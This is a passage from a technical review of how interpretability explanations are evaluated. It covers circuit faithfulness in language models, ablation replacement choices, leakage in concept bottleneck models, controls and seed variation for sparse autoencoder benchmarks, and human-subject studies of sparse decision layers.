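*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) leaves out the baseline and divides the answer's probability when only the circuit is working by its probability in the full model. The paper tests a small model trained on children's stories, in which only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP block are active at a time. For a sentence about a hungry boy, the model predicted "eat" with a probability of 0.98. A circuit of 11 neurons kept 95% of that probability, and removing the circuit left 20%. The method reached 95% within 50 neurons on 14 of 15 further prompts, with a median of 12 neurons. However, it chose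 the neurons for each prompt by searching for sets that did well on these same measures on that prompt. The results therefore show that small sufficient sets exist for single predictions, but not that the same neurons would explain another sentence. Marks and colleagues, by contrast, tested their circuits on sentences they had not used to find them.

### Circuits of SAE latents and circuits of neurons

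Marks and colleagues compared the neurons of Pythia-70M, a small language model, with the latents of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that they had trained on every layer. To find the important units, they estimated how much m would change if each unit took the value it has in a contrasting sentence, such as one with "parent" in place of "parents". Fewer than 100 nodes in the SAE circuits accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. They had to remove hundreds of neurons to eliminate the performance, but only a few SAE nodes.

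The comparison gives the SAEs one advantage, because Marks and colleagues let the SAE circuits include reconstruction errors as nodes. These errors amounted to 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations. Each error node is a whole list of activations, so it can hold far more information than one neuron. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that error nodes and neurons are not fairly comparable, and they also report results without the error nodes. Leaving out the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the model, while leaving out those in the attention and MLP layers did less damage. The SAE circuits were therefore faithful partly because they included information that the SAEs had failed to explain.

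A circuit small enough to understand may also be much less faithful. For sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", Marks and colleagues raised the threshold for including a node until the circuit was small enough to annotate by hand. They could clearly interpret the resulting 86 nodes as detecting the subject's number and carrying it past the intervening clause, but the circuit's faithfulness was only 0.21. They also left the earliest layers intact during these tests, because units there respond to specific words that may not appear in the test sentences.

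Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that the earlier comparison used the wrong neurons. An MLP block first computes a long list of activations and then mixes them into a shorter output. Marks and colleagues used the entries of the mixed output as neurons. Arora and colleagues used the activations before the mixing. Each of these is the output of a separate nonlinear function, so it is more likely to have a distinct role. In Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger model than Pythia-70M, this change made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

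Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap by changing how they ranked the units. They had used integrated gradients, which estimates a unit's effect by measuring the model's sensitivity at several points between two values. They replaced it with RelP, which treats the model's nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers for a given sentence and needs one backward pass instead of ten. They used this simplified model only to choose units and tested the resulting circuits in the original model. About 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, roughly matching SAE latents, and the neurons need no error nodes.

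This is good evidence that much of the apparent advantage of SAE latents came from a poor choice of neurons and a poor ranking. It doesn't show that latents and neurons are equally easy to understand. Raters in the study by Marks and colleagues found latents easier to interpret than neurons, although the neurons they rated were the mixed ones. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. To explain how Llama works out the capital of the state containing Dallas, which requires identifying Texas first, they selected 257 neurons and then picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions. When they also tried to select the connections between neurons, they needed about 100,000 to exceed 80% faithfulness.

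Faithful behaviour also doesn't guarantee that SAE latents are the units the model computes with. Korznikov and colleagues could check this because the neurons in their sparse model are known. They gave an SAE the correct dictionary size and number of active items, then compared each neuron's output direction with the nearest direction in the dictionary. The average similarity was 0.465, where 1 is a perfect match. A transcoder, which learns to predict a block's output from its input instead of reconstructing the output, reached 0.709.

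### Whether a circuit belongs to its task

A circuit can pass both tests and still explain little about a particular task, because removing units that every task needs will also ruin performance on the one under study. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, therefore add two requirements. A circuit should be consistent, meaning that mostly the same units appear for different examples of the task, and specific, meaning that removing it damages its own task more than others.

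The study covered five language models on six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, it selected the 10% of units with the highest estimated importance. A task's circuit consists of the units selected for at least half of its examples. Consistency is the average share of an example's selected units that belong to the task's circuit. Specificity is the loss of accuracy from removing the task's own circuit minus the average loss from removing the other five tasks' circuits.

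| Units | Ranking method | Consistency (median) | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole attention heads and MLP blocks | Integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Whole attention heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | Integrated gradients | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of whole heads and blocks are consistent across examples but hardly specific, whereas circuits of neurons are specific but use mostly different neurons for each example. In the one model where Li and Subramani tried SAE latents, the latents were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

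Ten per cent of the neurons is about 23,000 to 35,000, far more than the 200 that Arora and colleagues needed for verb agreement. Many of the lower-ranked neurons may hardly matter, and including them would make the lists look less consistent than the important part of the computation is. But neurons remained much less consistent than heads and blocks at every circuit size Li and Subramani tried, down to 1%.

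They also compared each circuit with a random set of other units of the same number and type, because removing enough of any network will damage it:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the full model

If a model is right 80% of the time, 60% with the random set removed and 20% with the circuit removed, necessity is 0.5. Necessity was clearly positive for most tasks. It was low for the logic task, even though the circuit of heads and blocks was consistent, so units can recur across examples without being needed. High necessity may be easier to reach for neurons than for whole blocks, since a randomly chosen neuron may be almost inactive on the inputs tested.

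The ranking method strongly affects which units are included in a circuit. For the same task, the circuits of heads and blocks that the two methods found shared only 23% of their combined units, while circuits for two different tasks, both found with integrated gradients, shared 56%. Someone comparing circuits found by different methods could easily mistake a difference between methods for a difference between tasks.

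Low consistency is a serious problem for the claim that a model performs a whole task using a few named neurons, but not necessarily for a short explanation of one decision, because a different photograph or sentence may involve different features.

### Training models to have small circuits

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) train models that are more likely to contain small circuits, instead of searching for them in an ordinary model. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, until only about one weight in a thousand remains in their sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few input and output connections. They also set about three in four activations to zero.

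They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they learned which units they could fix at their average values while keeping the loss at 0.15, equivalent to giving the right choice a probability of about 86%. The circuits formed by the remaining units had roughly one sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. The models still performed the task when everything outside its circuit was fixed, but their performance was severely damaged when only the circuit was fixed.

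The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has opened a string, and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. An attention head later uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the mark's type from the second neuron.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text and uses a high average as a sign of a nested list. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a long list should dilute the average and cause the model to close a nested list with only one bracket. The complete model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence than a good ablation score, because the explanation correctly predicted a failure on inputs that were not used to find the circuit.

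These sparse models are very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. Keeping sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights remains difficult. A researcher needed roughly a day to understand each of three chosen circuits, including time spent removing leftover nodes by hand. As with a sparse decision layer, the circuit explains the newly trained model, not an existing dense one. Gao and colleagues have begun training sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with learned translations between their activations, but describe the results as preliminary.

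### What takes the removed feature's place

A unit always has some value, so removing it means choosing another value for it. The studies in this section made different choices:

| Study | Replacement |
|---|---|
| Bhusal and colleagues | Zero |
| Korznikov and colleagues | Zero |
| Li and Subramani | Zero, with the average as a check |
| Marks and colleagues | The average at the same position in the task's sentences |
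| Arora and colleagues | The average over the data set, with zero as a check |
| Gao and colleagues | The average over the training text |

Zero is a natural replacement value for a feature that is usually off. But suppose a feature always lies between 8 and 12, and is 10.5 for this input. Replacing it with its average of 10 changes it by only 0.5, while replacing it with zero gives the later layers a value that never occurred in training. They may then fail because the value is unusual rather than because the information is missing. An average can also be a value that never occurs, such as 5 for a feature that is 0 on half the inputs and 10 on the rest.

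What the test removes depends on the data used for the average. Marks and colleagues average over sentences of the same form, so the averages still carry the information that a verb should come next and remove only what distinguishes one sentence from another. Their circuits don't have to include the units that recognise the form of the sentence. Gao and colleagues average over all kinds of code, which also removes information about the task. Their circuits may therefore need units that could be left out under the other test, and the same circuit could pass one test and fail the other.

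A third option is resampling, which replaces the feature's value with its value on another real input. The feature can take this value, although the combination with the other features may still be new. However, the new value can also add evidence from the other input. Replacing a plural detector's value for "The parents" with its value for "The parent" removes the evidence for "are" and may add evidence for "is". The test then measures the effect of the difference between the two sentences, so the result depends on which sentence supplies the new value.

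Testing more than one replacement value is a partial remedy. Li and Subramani repeated their experiments with averages instead of zeros and reached the same conclusions, which makes it less likely that the zeros caused their main results. Comparing a circuit with a random set of units also helps, because removing either one creates unfamiliar activations, though not necessarily equally unfamiliar ones.

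### Retraining and filling in

The same problem arises when researchers test explanations by blacking out pixels, and that work has produced two remedies. ROAR (remove and retrain) deletes from every image the pixels that an explanation ranks highest, then trains a new network on the altered images. Because the new network has seen such images in training, a fall in accuracy is better evidence that the deleted pixels held useful information. But the researcher must train a new network for every explanation method and every share of pixels removed. The new network may also learn to use evidence that the original ignored, just as the concept bottleneck model of Shi and colleagues recovered much of its accuracy after retraining. A pixel the original network relied on can therefore look unimportant if another pixel carries the same information.

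ROAD (remove and debias) keeps the original network and replaces each removed pixel with an estimate from the surrounding pixels plus a little noise. In *Smaller is Better*, Suwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) prefer it to ROAR because it avoids compute-intensive retraining, and to ordinary deletion because it avoids giving the network unfamiliar images. They used it to compare explanations of traffic-sign classifiers, removing the most relevant pixels first, and concluded that pruning a network's weights made the explanations more faithful.

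ROAD depends on how well neighbouring pixels predict the missing ones. If the prediction is too good, filling in the pixels restores the evidence that the test was supposed to remove. Deep features are harder to fill in because the units in a list don't have neighbours in the way that pixels do. One could estimate a missing feature from all the others, but a feature with a near-copy would then return almost unchanged and appear unnecessary, even if the network used both.

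### Optimising the test itself

In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) turn the insertion and deletion curves into a training objective. Their method, Ra-NEM, leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a second network to rank the pixels of each image. Each training step picks a random number k, keeps the k highest-ranked pixels, masks the others, and runs the classifier. The second network learns to choose pixels that keep the classifier's output close to the original. Because k varies, this improves the whole insertion curve. A hard cut-off would prevent training by gradients, so the method adds random noise to the ranking.

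Their analysis also shows how much the order of removal matters. Møller and colleagues define deletion as removing the least important pixels first. The insertion and deletion curves then test the same sets of remaining pixels. If they also use the same replacement, the two areas add up to 1, so the second score adds no information. Researchers often use a blurred image for insertion and zeros for deletion, so any extra information comes from the difference in replacement. Bhusal and colleagues delete the most important concepts first, which leaves the lowest-ranked ones, so their two scores test different things.

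A ranking can be the best at every length only if the best set of each size contains the best smaller sets. Interactions between features can break this condition. Suppose feature C alone preserves 60% of the output, while A and B preserve all of it together but nothing separately. The best single feature is C, but the best pair is A and B, so no ranking can have both the best first feature and the best first two.

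Møller and colleagues report that Ra-NEM is on average more faithful, faster and more robust than existing methods. Its high insertion scores are weak evidence that it explains the classifier better, because it was trained to maximise them. Ra-NEM could score well by selecting pixels that trigger the right output when everything else is masked, even if the classifier relies on other evidence when given the whole image. Tests outside the training objective are more useful evidence. Møller and colleagues checked that the rankings stay stable when the image changes slightly, and that they change when the classifier's weights are randomised, as they should if they depend on the classifier.

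## Comparing sparse and dense explanations on equal terms

A concept bottleneck model classifies from named concept scores alone, but those scores can carry information about the class that the concepts' names don't express. Researchers call this information leakage. Because of it, a concept bottleneck model that is nearly as accurate as an ordinary dense network may not owe that accuracy to the named concepts.

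### Measuring leakage

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define the amount of leakage as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here y is the correct class, c lists the concepts actually present, and ĉ lists the model's concept scores. H(y | c) is the uncertainty about the class that remains for someone who knows the true concepts, and H(y | ĉ, c) is what remains if they also know the scores. In the earlier "stripes" example, if half the images show zebras and half show tigers, the true concept leaves one bit of uncertainty. The slightly different scores for the two animals remove it, so one bit has leaked.

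Leakage occurs when the true concepts don't contain everything in the image that helps to predict the class. One remedy is to round each score to yes or no, which gives "hard" concepts. Makonnen and colleagues cite earlier work in which hard concepts reduced leakage but didn't eliminate it. For example, a model could still leak information about the class by wrongly answering "no stripes" for every tiger.

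Hard concepts can also lower accuracy, since rounding discards legitimate uncertainty too. Park (2026) trained models with soft and hard concepts several times each in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*. On a bird dataset, soft concepts gave 67.5% accuracy and hard ones 67.3%, a smaller difference than the variation between runs. On CIFAR-100, hard concepts reduced accuracy from 39.3% to 38.0%.

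Makonnen and colleagues estimate leakage by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true concepts plus the scores. On artificial data, their estimates generally fell as they reduced the real leakage, although a few were negative, which real leakage cannot be. The method also needs correct concept labels, which many recent models lack because a language model proposes the concepts and another model labels the images. A more practical check is to test how well a model performs with meaningless concepts.

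### Why random concepts can be accurate

Srivastava and colleagues proved that a concept layer needs no training at all to support an accurate classifier. Suppose a network has d deep features, and each of k "concepts" is a weighted sum of them, with weights drawn at random from a standard normal distribution. Take any linear classifier that uses the features directly, with weights w. The best linear classifier that sees only the random concepts approximates its output with an expected squared error E(k), where

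- E(k) ≤ λmax × (1 − k/d) × ‖w‖² if k is less than d
- E(k) = 0 if k is at least d

λmax is the largest variance of the features along any direction, and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. With d = 2,048 and k = 1,024, the factor 1 − k/d is one half, so the error is at most half of λmax‖w‖². With 1,536 random concepts the limit is a quarter, and with 2,048 the error is zero.

Each random concept measures the features along one direction, so k concepts cover k of the d dimensions. On average, a share 1 − k/d of the squared length of w lies outside them, and none does once k reaches d. For example, suppose a network has two features and a class's logit is 2h₁ + h₂. If two random concepts are g₁ = 0.5h₁ + 1.5h₂ and g₂ = h₁ − h₂, then 1.5g₁ + 1.25g₂ equals 2h₁ + h₂, so the new classifier reproduces the logit exactly. Naming g₁ "yellow head" and g₂ "long tail" would not change its accuracy.

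The limit can be far above the actual error. If the 2,048 features varied along only nine directions, nine random concepts would be enough to reconstruct them. So a model with far fewer concepts than features can still leak nearly all the information in those features.

### Counting weights

The theorem lets the final classifier use every concept. Srivastava and colleagues therefore propose comparing models at the same number of effective concepts (NEC):

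NEC = number of non-zero weights in the final layer / number of classes

They report accuracy at NEC = 5 and average accuracy over NEC = 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. To reach a given NEC, they follow the GLM-SAGA regularisation path to the nearest layer, then remove the smallest weights until the NEC matches the target.

The table gives their results in per cent. The random layer is an untrained concept layer, and LF-CBM and VLG-CBM are trained ones.

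| Task and network | Random, NEC 5 | LF-CBM, NEC 5 | VLG-CBM, NEC 5 | Random, average | LF-CBM, average | VLG-CBM, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, ResNet-18 | 68.91 | 53.51 | 75.79 | 73.44 | 69.11 | 75.82 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 41.49 | 60.30 | 73.15 | 61.97 | 67.92 | 73.98 |
| Birds, CLIP | 25.37 | 31.35 | 60.38 | 40.13 | 52.70 | 66.03 |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.04 | 52.88 | 59.74 | 39.63 | 62.24 | 62.70 |
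| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 67.55 | 84.05 | 88.55 | 77.45 | 85.43 | 88.63 |

A low NEC limits leakage but does not remove it. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, the layer of random concepts averages 61.97% accuracy but reaches only 41.49% at NEC = 5. On birds with a ResNet-18, it still reaches 68.91%, while LF-CBM, whose concepts are trained and named, reaches 53.51%. Guessing among the 200 species would give 0.5%.

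The random layer probably does so well here because the ResNet-18 already distinguishes these species. The layer has 512 random concepts, as many as the network has features, so by the theorem it loses nothing. The sparse classifier can then use a different five of the 512 for each species. With CLIP, a general-purpose network, the random layer reaches only 25.37% on the same birds.

The random layer's score also changes how to interpret the other scores. With the ResNet networks, VLG-CBM scores slightly higher on birds than on ImageNet, but it beats the random layer by only 7 points on birds, compared with 32 on ImageNet.

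Comparing models at the same NEC can still be unfair. In the CLIP comparison on birds, LM4CV scored 3.63%, far below the random layer. Its final layer is dense, so Srivastava and colleagues brought it to NEC = 5 by allowing it only five concepts in total for all 200 species, while the other models could use a different five for each species. LaBo also had no way to control NEC, but they fitted a sparse layer on its full set of concepts, and it scored 41.97%. Fitting a sparse layer on LM4CV's full set of concepts would have been fairer.

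### Counting contributions

NEC also restricts models with few classes more than those with many. With three classes, NEC = 5 allows at most 15 concepts in the whole model. That may be too few for a class as varied as the pineapples described earlier.

De Santis and colleagues therefore introduced the number of contributing concepts (NCC) in March 2026. For each image and class, they multiply each concept's score by its weight, ignore the sign, and sort the results from largest to smallest. If these sorted contributions are u₁ to u_K, then

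NCC = average over images and classes of the smallest κ for which u₁ + … + u_κ ≥ τ × (u₁ + … + u_K)

The coverage level τ is the share of the total that the listed concepts must account for, and De Santis and colleagues set it to 0.95. The following made-up example shows contributions to the class "pineapple" for two photographs.

| Concept | Growing in a field | Peeled and sliced |
|---|---|---|
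| Spiky leaves | 5.0 | 0.1 |
| Brown rind | 3.5 | 0.1 |
| Soil | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Yellow flesh | 0.1 | 6.0 |
| Round slices | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| Plate | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| **Total** | **10.0** | **10.0** |

For the photograph taken in the field, the top three concepts add up to 9.7, which passes the threshold of 9.5. For the photograph of sliced pineapple, the top two are enough, adding up to 9.6. The class therefore averages 2.5 concepts per photograph, although it has six non-zero weights. Unlike NCC, NEC would penalise the model for covering both kinds of photograph.

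At τ = 1, NCC equals NEC as long as no concept score is exactly zero. At τ = 0.95, the difference between them matters most when there are few classes. On a data set with seven kinds of skin lesion, De Santis and colleagues' model used 29 concepts and scored 69.38% at NEC = 5, and used 47 concepts and scored 72.75% at NCC = 5. On ImageNet, the gain was only about one point.

NCC also has weaknesses. It averages over every class, including those the model rejects. If an ImageNet model needed 50 concepts for the class it chose and 5 for each of the other 999, its NCC would be about 5. De Santis and colleagues mention that one can calculate NCC for the predicted class alone, which seems better for judging explanations of decisions. NCC also treats each logit separately, so in the fox example it would give the most weight to the fur texture, which doesn't affect the decision.

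### When the labels give away the class

An untrained layer can't reveal leakage that enters during training. In VLG-CBM, a language model proposes concepts for each class, and an object detector looks for each concept only in images of the classes it was proposed for. If "forked tail" is proposed for just one species, only images of that species can be labeled as having it, so learning to detect the concept is almost the same as learning to detect the species.

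This is how VLG-CBM could do so well with random phrases such as "bird pizza" in the experiment by De Santis and colleagues. With these phrases, the model nearly matched the original network at an NCC of about 1.5, just as it did with real concepts. VLG-CBM's lead over the untrained random layer is therefore poor evidence that its accuracy comes from its named concepts, at least on birds.

When the detector searched for every concept in every image, accuracy fell substantially for both real and random concepts. Real concepts then gave slightly higher accuracy than random ones at low NCC.

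Their own model, Mechanistic CBM (M-CBM), takes its concepts from the network it is meant to approximate. They train an SAE on the network's deep features and ask GPT-4.1 to name each latent from images that do and don't activate it. GPT-4.1 then labels about 1,000 images per concept, spread across the classes. Finally, they train a new concept layer on these labels and a sparse classifier on top. The table gives accuracy in per cent at NCC = 5.

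| Model | Birds | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 76.67 | 79.37 | 76.15 |
| M-CBM | 73.70 | 72.75 | 72.18 |
| VLG-CBM, every concept checked in every image | 69.12 | 64.55 | – |
| LF-CBM | 58.08 | 61.44 | 62.20 |

M-CBM is three to seven points less accurate than the original network, a smaller drop than for the other concept models. On birds, its real concepts give higher accuracy than random words at an NCC of 3 to 5, but similar accuracy from about 10 upwards. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that controlling NCC does not eliminate leakage, because models trained on random words still do far better than chance.

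Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. They replaced GPT-4.1 with an open-source model that gave vaguer names and poorer labels. On birds, the score for how well M-CBM predicted its own concept labels fell from 90.0 to 74.5, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, but its average accuracy for NCC values from 5 to 30 fell only from 74.18% to 74.02%. On ImageNet, the concept score fell by a similar amount, and average accuracy dropped by about five points. De Santis and colleagues suggest that data sets such as the bird one may be more prone to leakage. If so, accuracy on those data sets is a poor measure of concept quality.

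### A fair comparison

These results suggest a procedure for comparing sparse and dense explanations:

1. Match sparsity. Compare the models at the same NEC or NCC, and let each choose its features from its full set.
2. Include random features. Test an untrained layer of the same size, and also run meaningless names through the entire training procedure, since each control can miss leakage that the other detects.
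3. Report the whole accuracy curve, from very few features to all of them. The dense model is the end point of this curve.
4. Repeat everything with different random seeds, the numbers that determine random choices such as a model's starting weights.

A single average is a poor substitute for the curve. Five of the six levels in the usual average are at 10 or above, where random words did about as well as M-CBM's real concepts on birds. The average on birds therefore mostly reflects accuracy that doesn't depend on what the concepts mean.

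### Random controls for sparse autoencoders

The same controls are useful for SAEs, which researchers often compare using SAEBench, a standard collection of tests. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran several of these tests on a trained SAE and two damaged copies. One copy kept the encoder but shuffled the latents' directions. The other had random weights and about as many active latents as the trained SAE.

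| Test | Trained | Directions shuffled | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing: predicting a concept from five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Sparse probing with a larger set of tasks | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretation: predicting activity from a description | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL: changing one fact about a thing but not others | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

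Shuffling made no difference to the first three scores because they depend only on when a latent is active. But the effect of removing a latent depends on its direction, so these scores can't show whether a named latent influences the model's output as an explanation implies. The random copy also scores about 0.74 on sparse probing, so 0.858 is less impressive than it looks.

Korznikov and colleagues built stronger controls by training SAEs with some parts held at or near random values. These controls scored close to ordinary SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing with RAVEL (0.73 against 0.72). They conclude that current tests aren't enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

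The most successful of these controls was only partly random. Each latent's direction could move during training as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more, so up to 36% of the direction's squared length could be new. In a layer with 2,304 dimensions, a purely random direction shares on average only 0.04% of its squared length with any given feature, so the permitted movement left a lot of room for learning. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the causal editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, and in one SAE design the explained variance dropped from 0.85 to 0.58. In one comparison, the control with fixed directions still matched the ordinary SAE on sparse probing with a single latent, at 0.70. These results are stronger evidence against sparse probing than against causal editing.

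### Variation between seeds

Rerunning a comparison can also change its result. Chanin scored the same SAE five times with different seeds and calculated how far apart two scores must be for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level. For two single runs, this threshold is about 3.93 times the standard deviation of the five scores. The threshold is only 0.008 for sparse probing with the larger set of tasks. It is 0.086 for spurious correlation removal (SCR) with 500 latents removed, which tests whether removing latents makes a classifier less biased. Averaging five runs of each SAE would lower the SCR threshold to about 0.032.

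Repeating a test doesn't help if it measures the wrong thing. On artificial data with known features, SCR ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of 35 trained ones. SCR scores with 500 latents removed also fell as SAEs were trained more. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP), which tests whether latents for one class affect only that class, showed the same decline. Chanin advises against using either metric.

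Training a new SAE adds variation. Chanin trained four similar variants with three seeds each, and only seven of 34 measures separated the variants better than chance. Four of those seven were reconstruction measures. On several of the others, including some versions of sparse probing, a different variant scored best with each seed, so a researcher who trained each variant once would have picked the best one more or less at random.

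The latents themselves also change with the training seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their seed. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both matched it to the same latent in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The two SAEs shared 42% of their latents in Pythia-160M, a small language model, and 30% in the much larger Llama 3 8B. Even with nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in each appeared in none of the others. Some of these had clear, accurate descriptions, so a convincing description doesn't show that a latent would reappear with a different seed.

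Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report less discouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each latent had a close match in the others. The average was about 75%, which is high partly because their test compared only decoder directions and their dictionaries were smaller. Most latents reappeared either nearly every time or almost never. Removing unstable latents did much less damage to reconstruction and next-word prediction than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents. As a group, the unstable latents covered much the same region of the layer in every run, so different SAEs seem to divide that region differently.

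An explanation that names an unstable latent may refer to something real, but which latent it names depends partly on the random seed. Such a latent has a small effect on average, though it could still matter for a particular decision. One remedy is to build the dictionary from latents that reappear across training runs. Gerasimov and colleagues did this, briefly retrained the dictionary, and found that it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE.

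The latents also keep changing with more data after reconstruction has almost stopped improving. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, from October 2026, compares SAEs trained on less data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million activations. For one design on the language model Gemma-2-2B, 2.2% of latents closely matched the reference after 5 million activations, and 28.9% after 50 million. In another design, a latent for medical topics was loosely matched with one for mathematical expressions and code. The study varies the amount of data rather than the seed, so it doesn't show how closely two full-length runs would agree.

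Repeated runs should therefore cover every step that involves chance. De Santis and colleagues trained M-CBM with three seeds and report a variation of only 0.13 points on birds at NCC = 5. But all three runs used the same concept labels, so this figure excludes variation from retraining the SAE or from having GPT-4.1 name and label the concepts again.

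## Testing with people

The tests described so far need only a network and data, so they can't show whether a person learns anything from reading a list of features. Studies with people have looked at three abilities: recognising what a feature responds to, predicting what the model will do, and catching the model's errors. Researchers may call any of these interpretability, but an explanation that helps with one doesn't necessarily help with the others.

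### Predicting the model, not the right answer

When people use an explanation to predict a model's output, their success is evidence that the explanation is faithful only if researchers compare their predictions with that output. Suppose a network classifies 80 of 100 photographs of foxes and wolves correctly, and two people read an explanation and then try to predict the network's answers.

| Person | Answers that match the true label | Answers that match the network |
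|---|---|---|
| Knows the animals and ignores the explanation | 100 | 80 |
| Follows a completely faithful explanation | 80 | 100 |

If the two people are scored against the true labels, the one who ignored the explanation does better, and the faithful explanation seems to do harm. The person who followed the explanation does better when the score is agreement with the network, but the other person still agrees with it 80 times because the network is usually right. The 20 photographs that the network gets wrong are the most informative, since the person who followed the explanation matches the network on all of them and the other person matches it on none.

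Researchers can also include a group that sees no explanation, or hide any information that would let people rely on their own knowledge. Even then, people can succeed with a false explanation if the feature it names usually appears alongside the one the network uses.

### Simulating a sparse and a dense layer

Wong and colleagues tested whether people could predict a model from its features without knowing which class it was looking for. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and chose 100 ImageNet classes at random. For each class they created ten tasks with a dense decision layer and ten with a sparse one, about 1,000 tasks per layer, as follows:

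1. Pick five features at random from those whose weight for the class is more than 5% of the largest weight.
2. Show each feature as a synthetic image, generated to activate it as strongly as possible, together with its weight on a scale from 0 to 100.
3. Rank the test images by the probability that the model gives to the class, and pick one image from the 90th to 95th percentile, one from the 98th to 99th, and one from above the 99.99th.
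4. Ask the workers which of the three images best matches what the model is looking for, without naming the class.

The correct answer is the image to which the model gives the highest probability, whatever the image really shows. Five workers did each task, and Wong and colleagues combined their answers in a vote weighted by each worker's confidence. The table shows the percentage of correct votes, which would be 33.33% with guessing.

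| Tasks | Dense layer | Sparse layer |
|---|---|---|
| All | 35.61 ± 3.09 | 63.02 ± 3.02 |
| Correct image belongs to the class | 44.02 ± 5.02 | 72.22 ± 4.74 |
| Correct image belongs to another class | 30.64 ± 3.65 | 57.33 ± 4.00 |

With the dense layer, the workers did little better than chance. With the sparse layer, they were right nearly twice as often.

The workers didn't know the class, but they might have guessed it from the synthetic images and then looked for a member of it. That may be why they did better when the correct image belonged to the class. Recognising the class can't account for the whole result, though. Judging from the averages, about three in five of the correct images belonged to other classes, and with the sparse layer the workers still chose 57% of those.

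The comparison between the layers is less clear. The sparse layer used an average of 39 features per class, so five features were about an eighth of the total. The dense layer used 2,048, so five were about one in 400. Leaving out features with very small weights narrows this difference by an unknown amount. The workers may have failed with the dense layer because they saw too little of it, even if its features were just as easy to understand.

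Five random features are also a poor explanation of a dense layer, since anyone writing a short explanation would choose the most important ones. Showing the top five for each layer would be a fairer test of feature highlighting. The sparse layer would probably still do better, because in the earlier ablation tests the top ten features of a robust dense layer preserved less accuracy than those of its sparse replacement. But the gap might be smaller than 27 points.

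How well people predict a network's decisions may also depend on the type of network. Wong and colleagues used a robust ResNet-50 because synthetic images from robust networks tend to be easier for people to interpret. Those from ordinary networks are often confusing, so people might predict an ordinary network less well even if its decision layer were equally sparse. The robust network is also less accurate, and its sparse version classified only 57.65% of the test images correctly.

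The 63% comes from a task in which workers had to tell an image in the top 0.01% from two outside the top 1%. This is much easier than predicting which of 1,000 classes the model will choose, so the 63% does not measure what share of the model's classifications a person could predict. The figure also describes the votes of small groups, and individual workers were probably right less often. It applies to the model with the sparse layer, not to the original dense network.

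### Naming the pattern that images share

In another study, Wong and colleagues used real photographs and an ordinary ResNet-50. For each layer, they selected 1,000 pairs of classes, such as marimbas and ice lollies, in which both classes had substantial weight on the same feature. For each pair, workers saw the three photographs from each class that activated the feature most strongly.

The workers knew the names of the classes. They said whether the six photographs shared a prominent pattern, described it in their own words, and judged whether it was part of each object or of its surroundings. Using two classes helps isolate the pattern, because three photographs of marimbas have many things in common unrelated to the feature. Wong and colleagues kept tasks with answers from at least three of the five workers and again combined the answers by a weighted vote.

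Workers identified a shared pattern in 20% more cases for the sparse layer. Both layers use the same deep features, so the sparse layer must have given substantial weight to features or pairs of classes whose patterns are easier to recognise. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on a robust network or on synthetic images.

However, workers may see a pattern other than the one that activates the feature. Photographs of marimbas and ice lollies might share both bright colours and parallel bars, and a worker who wrote "bright colours" would count as having found a pattern even if the feature responded only to the bars. To check the description, researchers would have to test whether new images with bright colours but no bars activated the feature. They could also show workers six unrelated photographs to measure how often people report a pattern when there is none.

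### Rating neurons and latents

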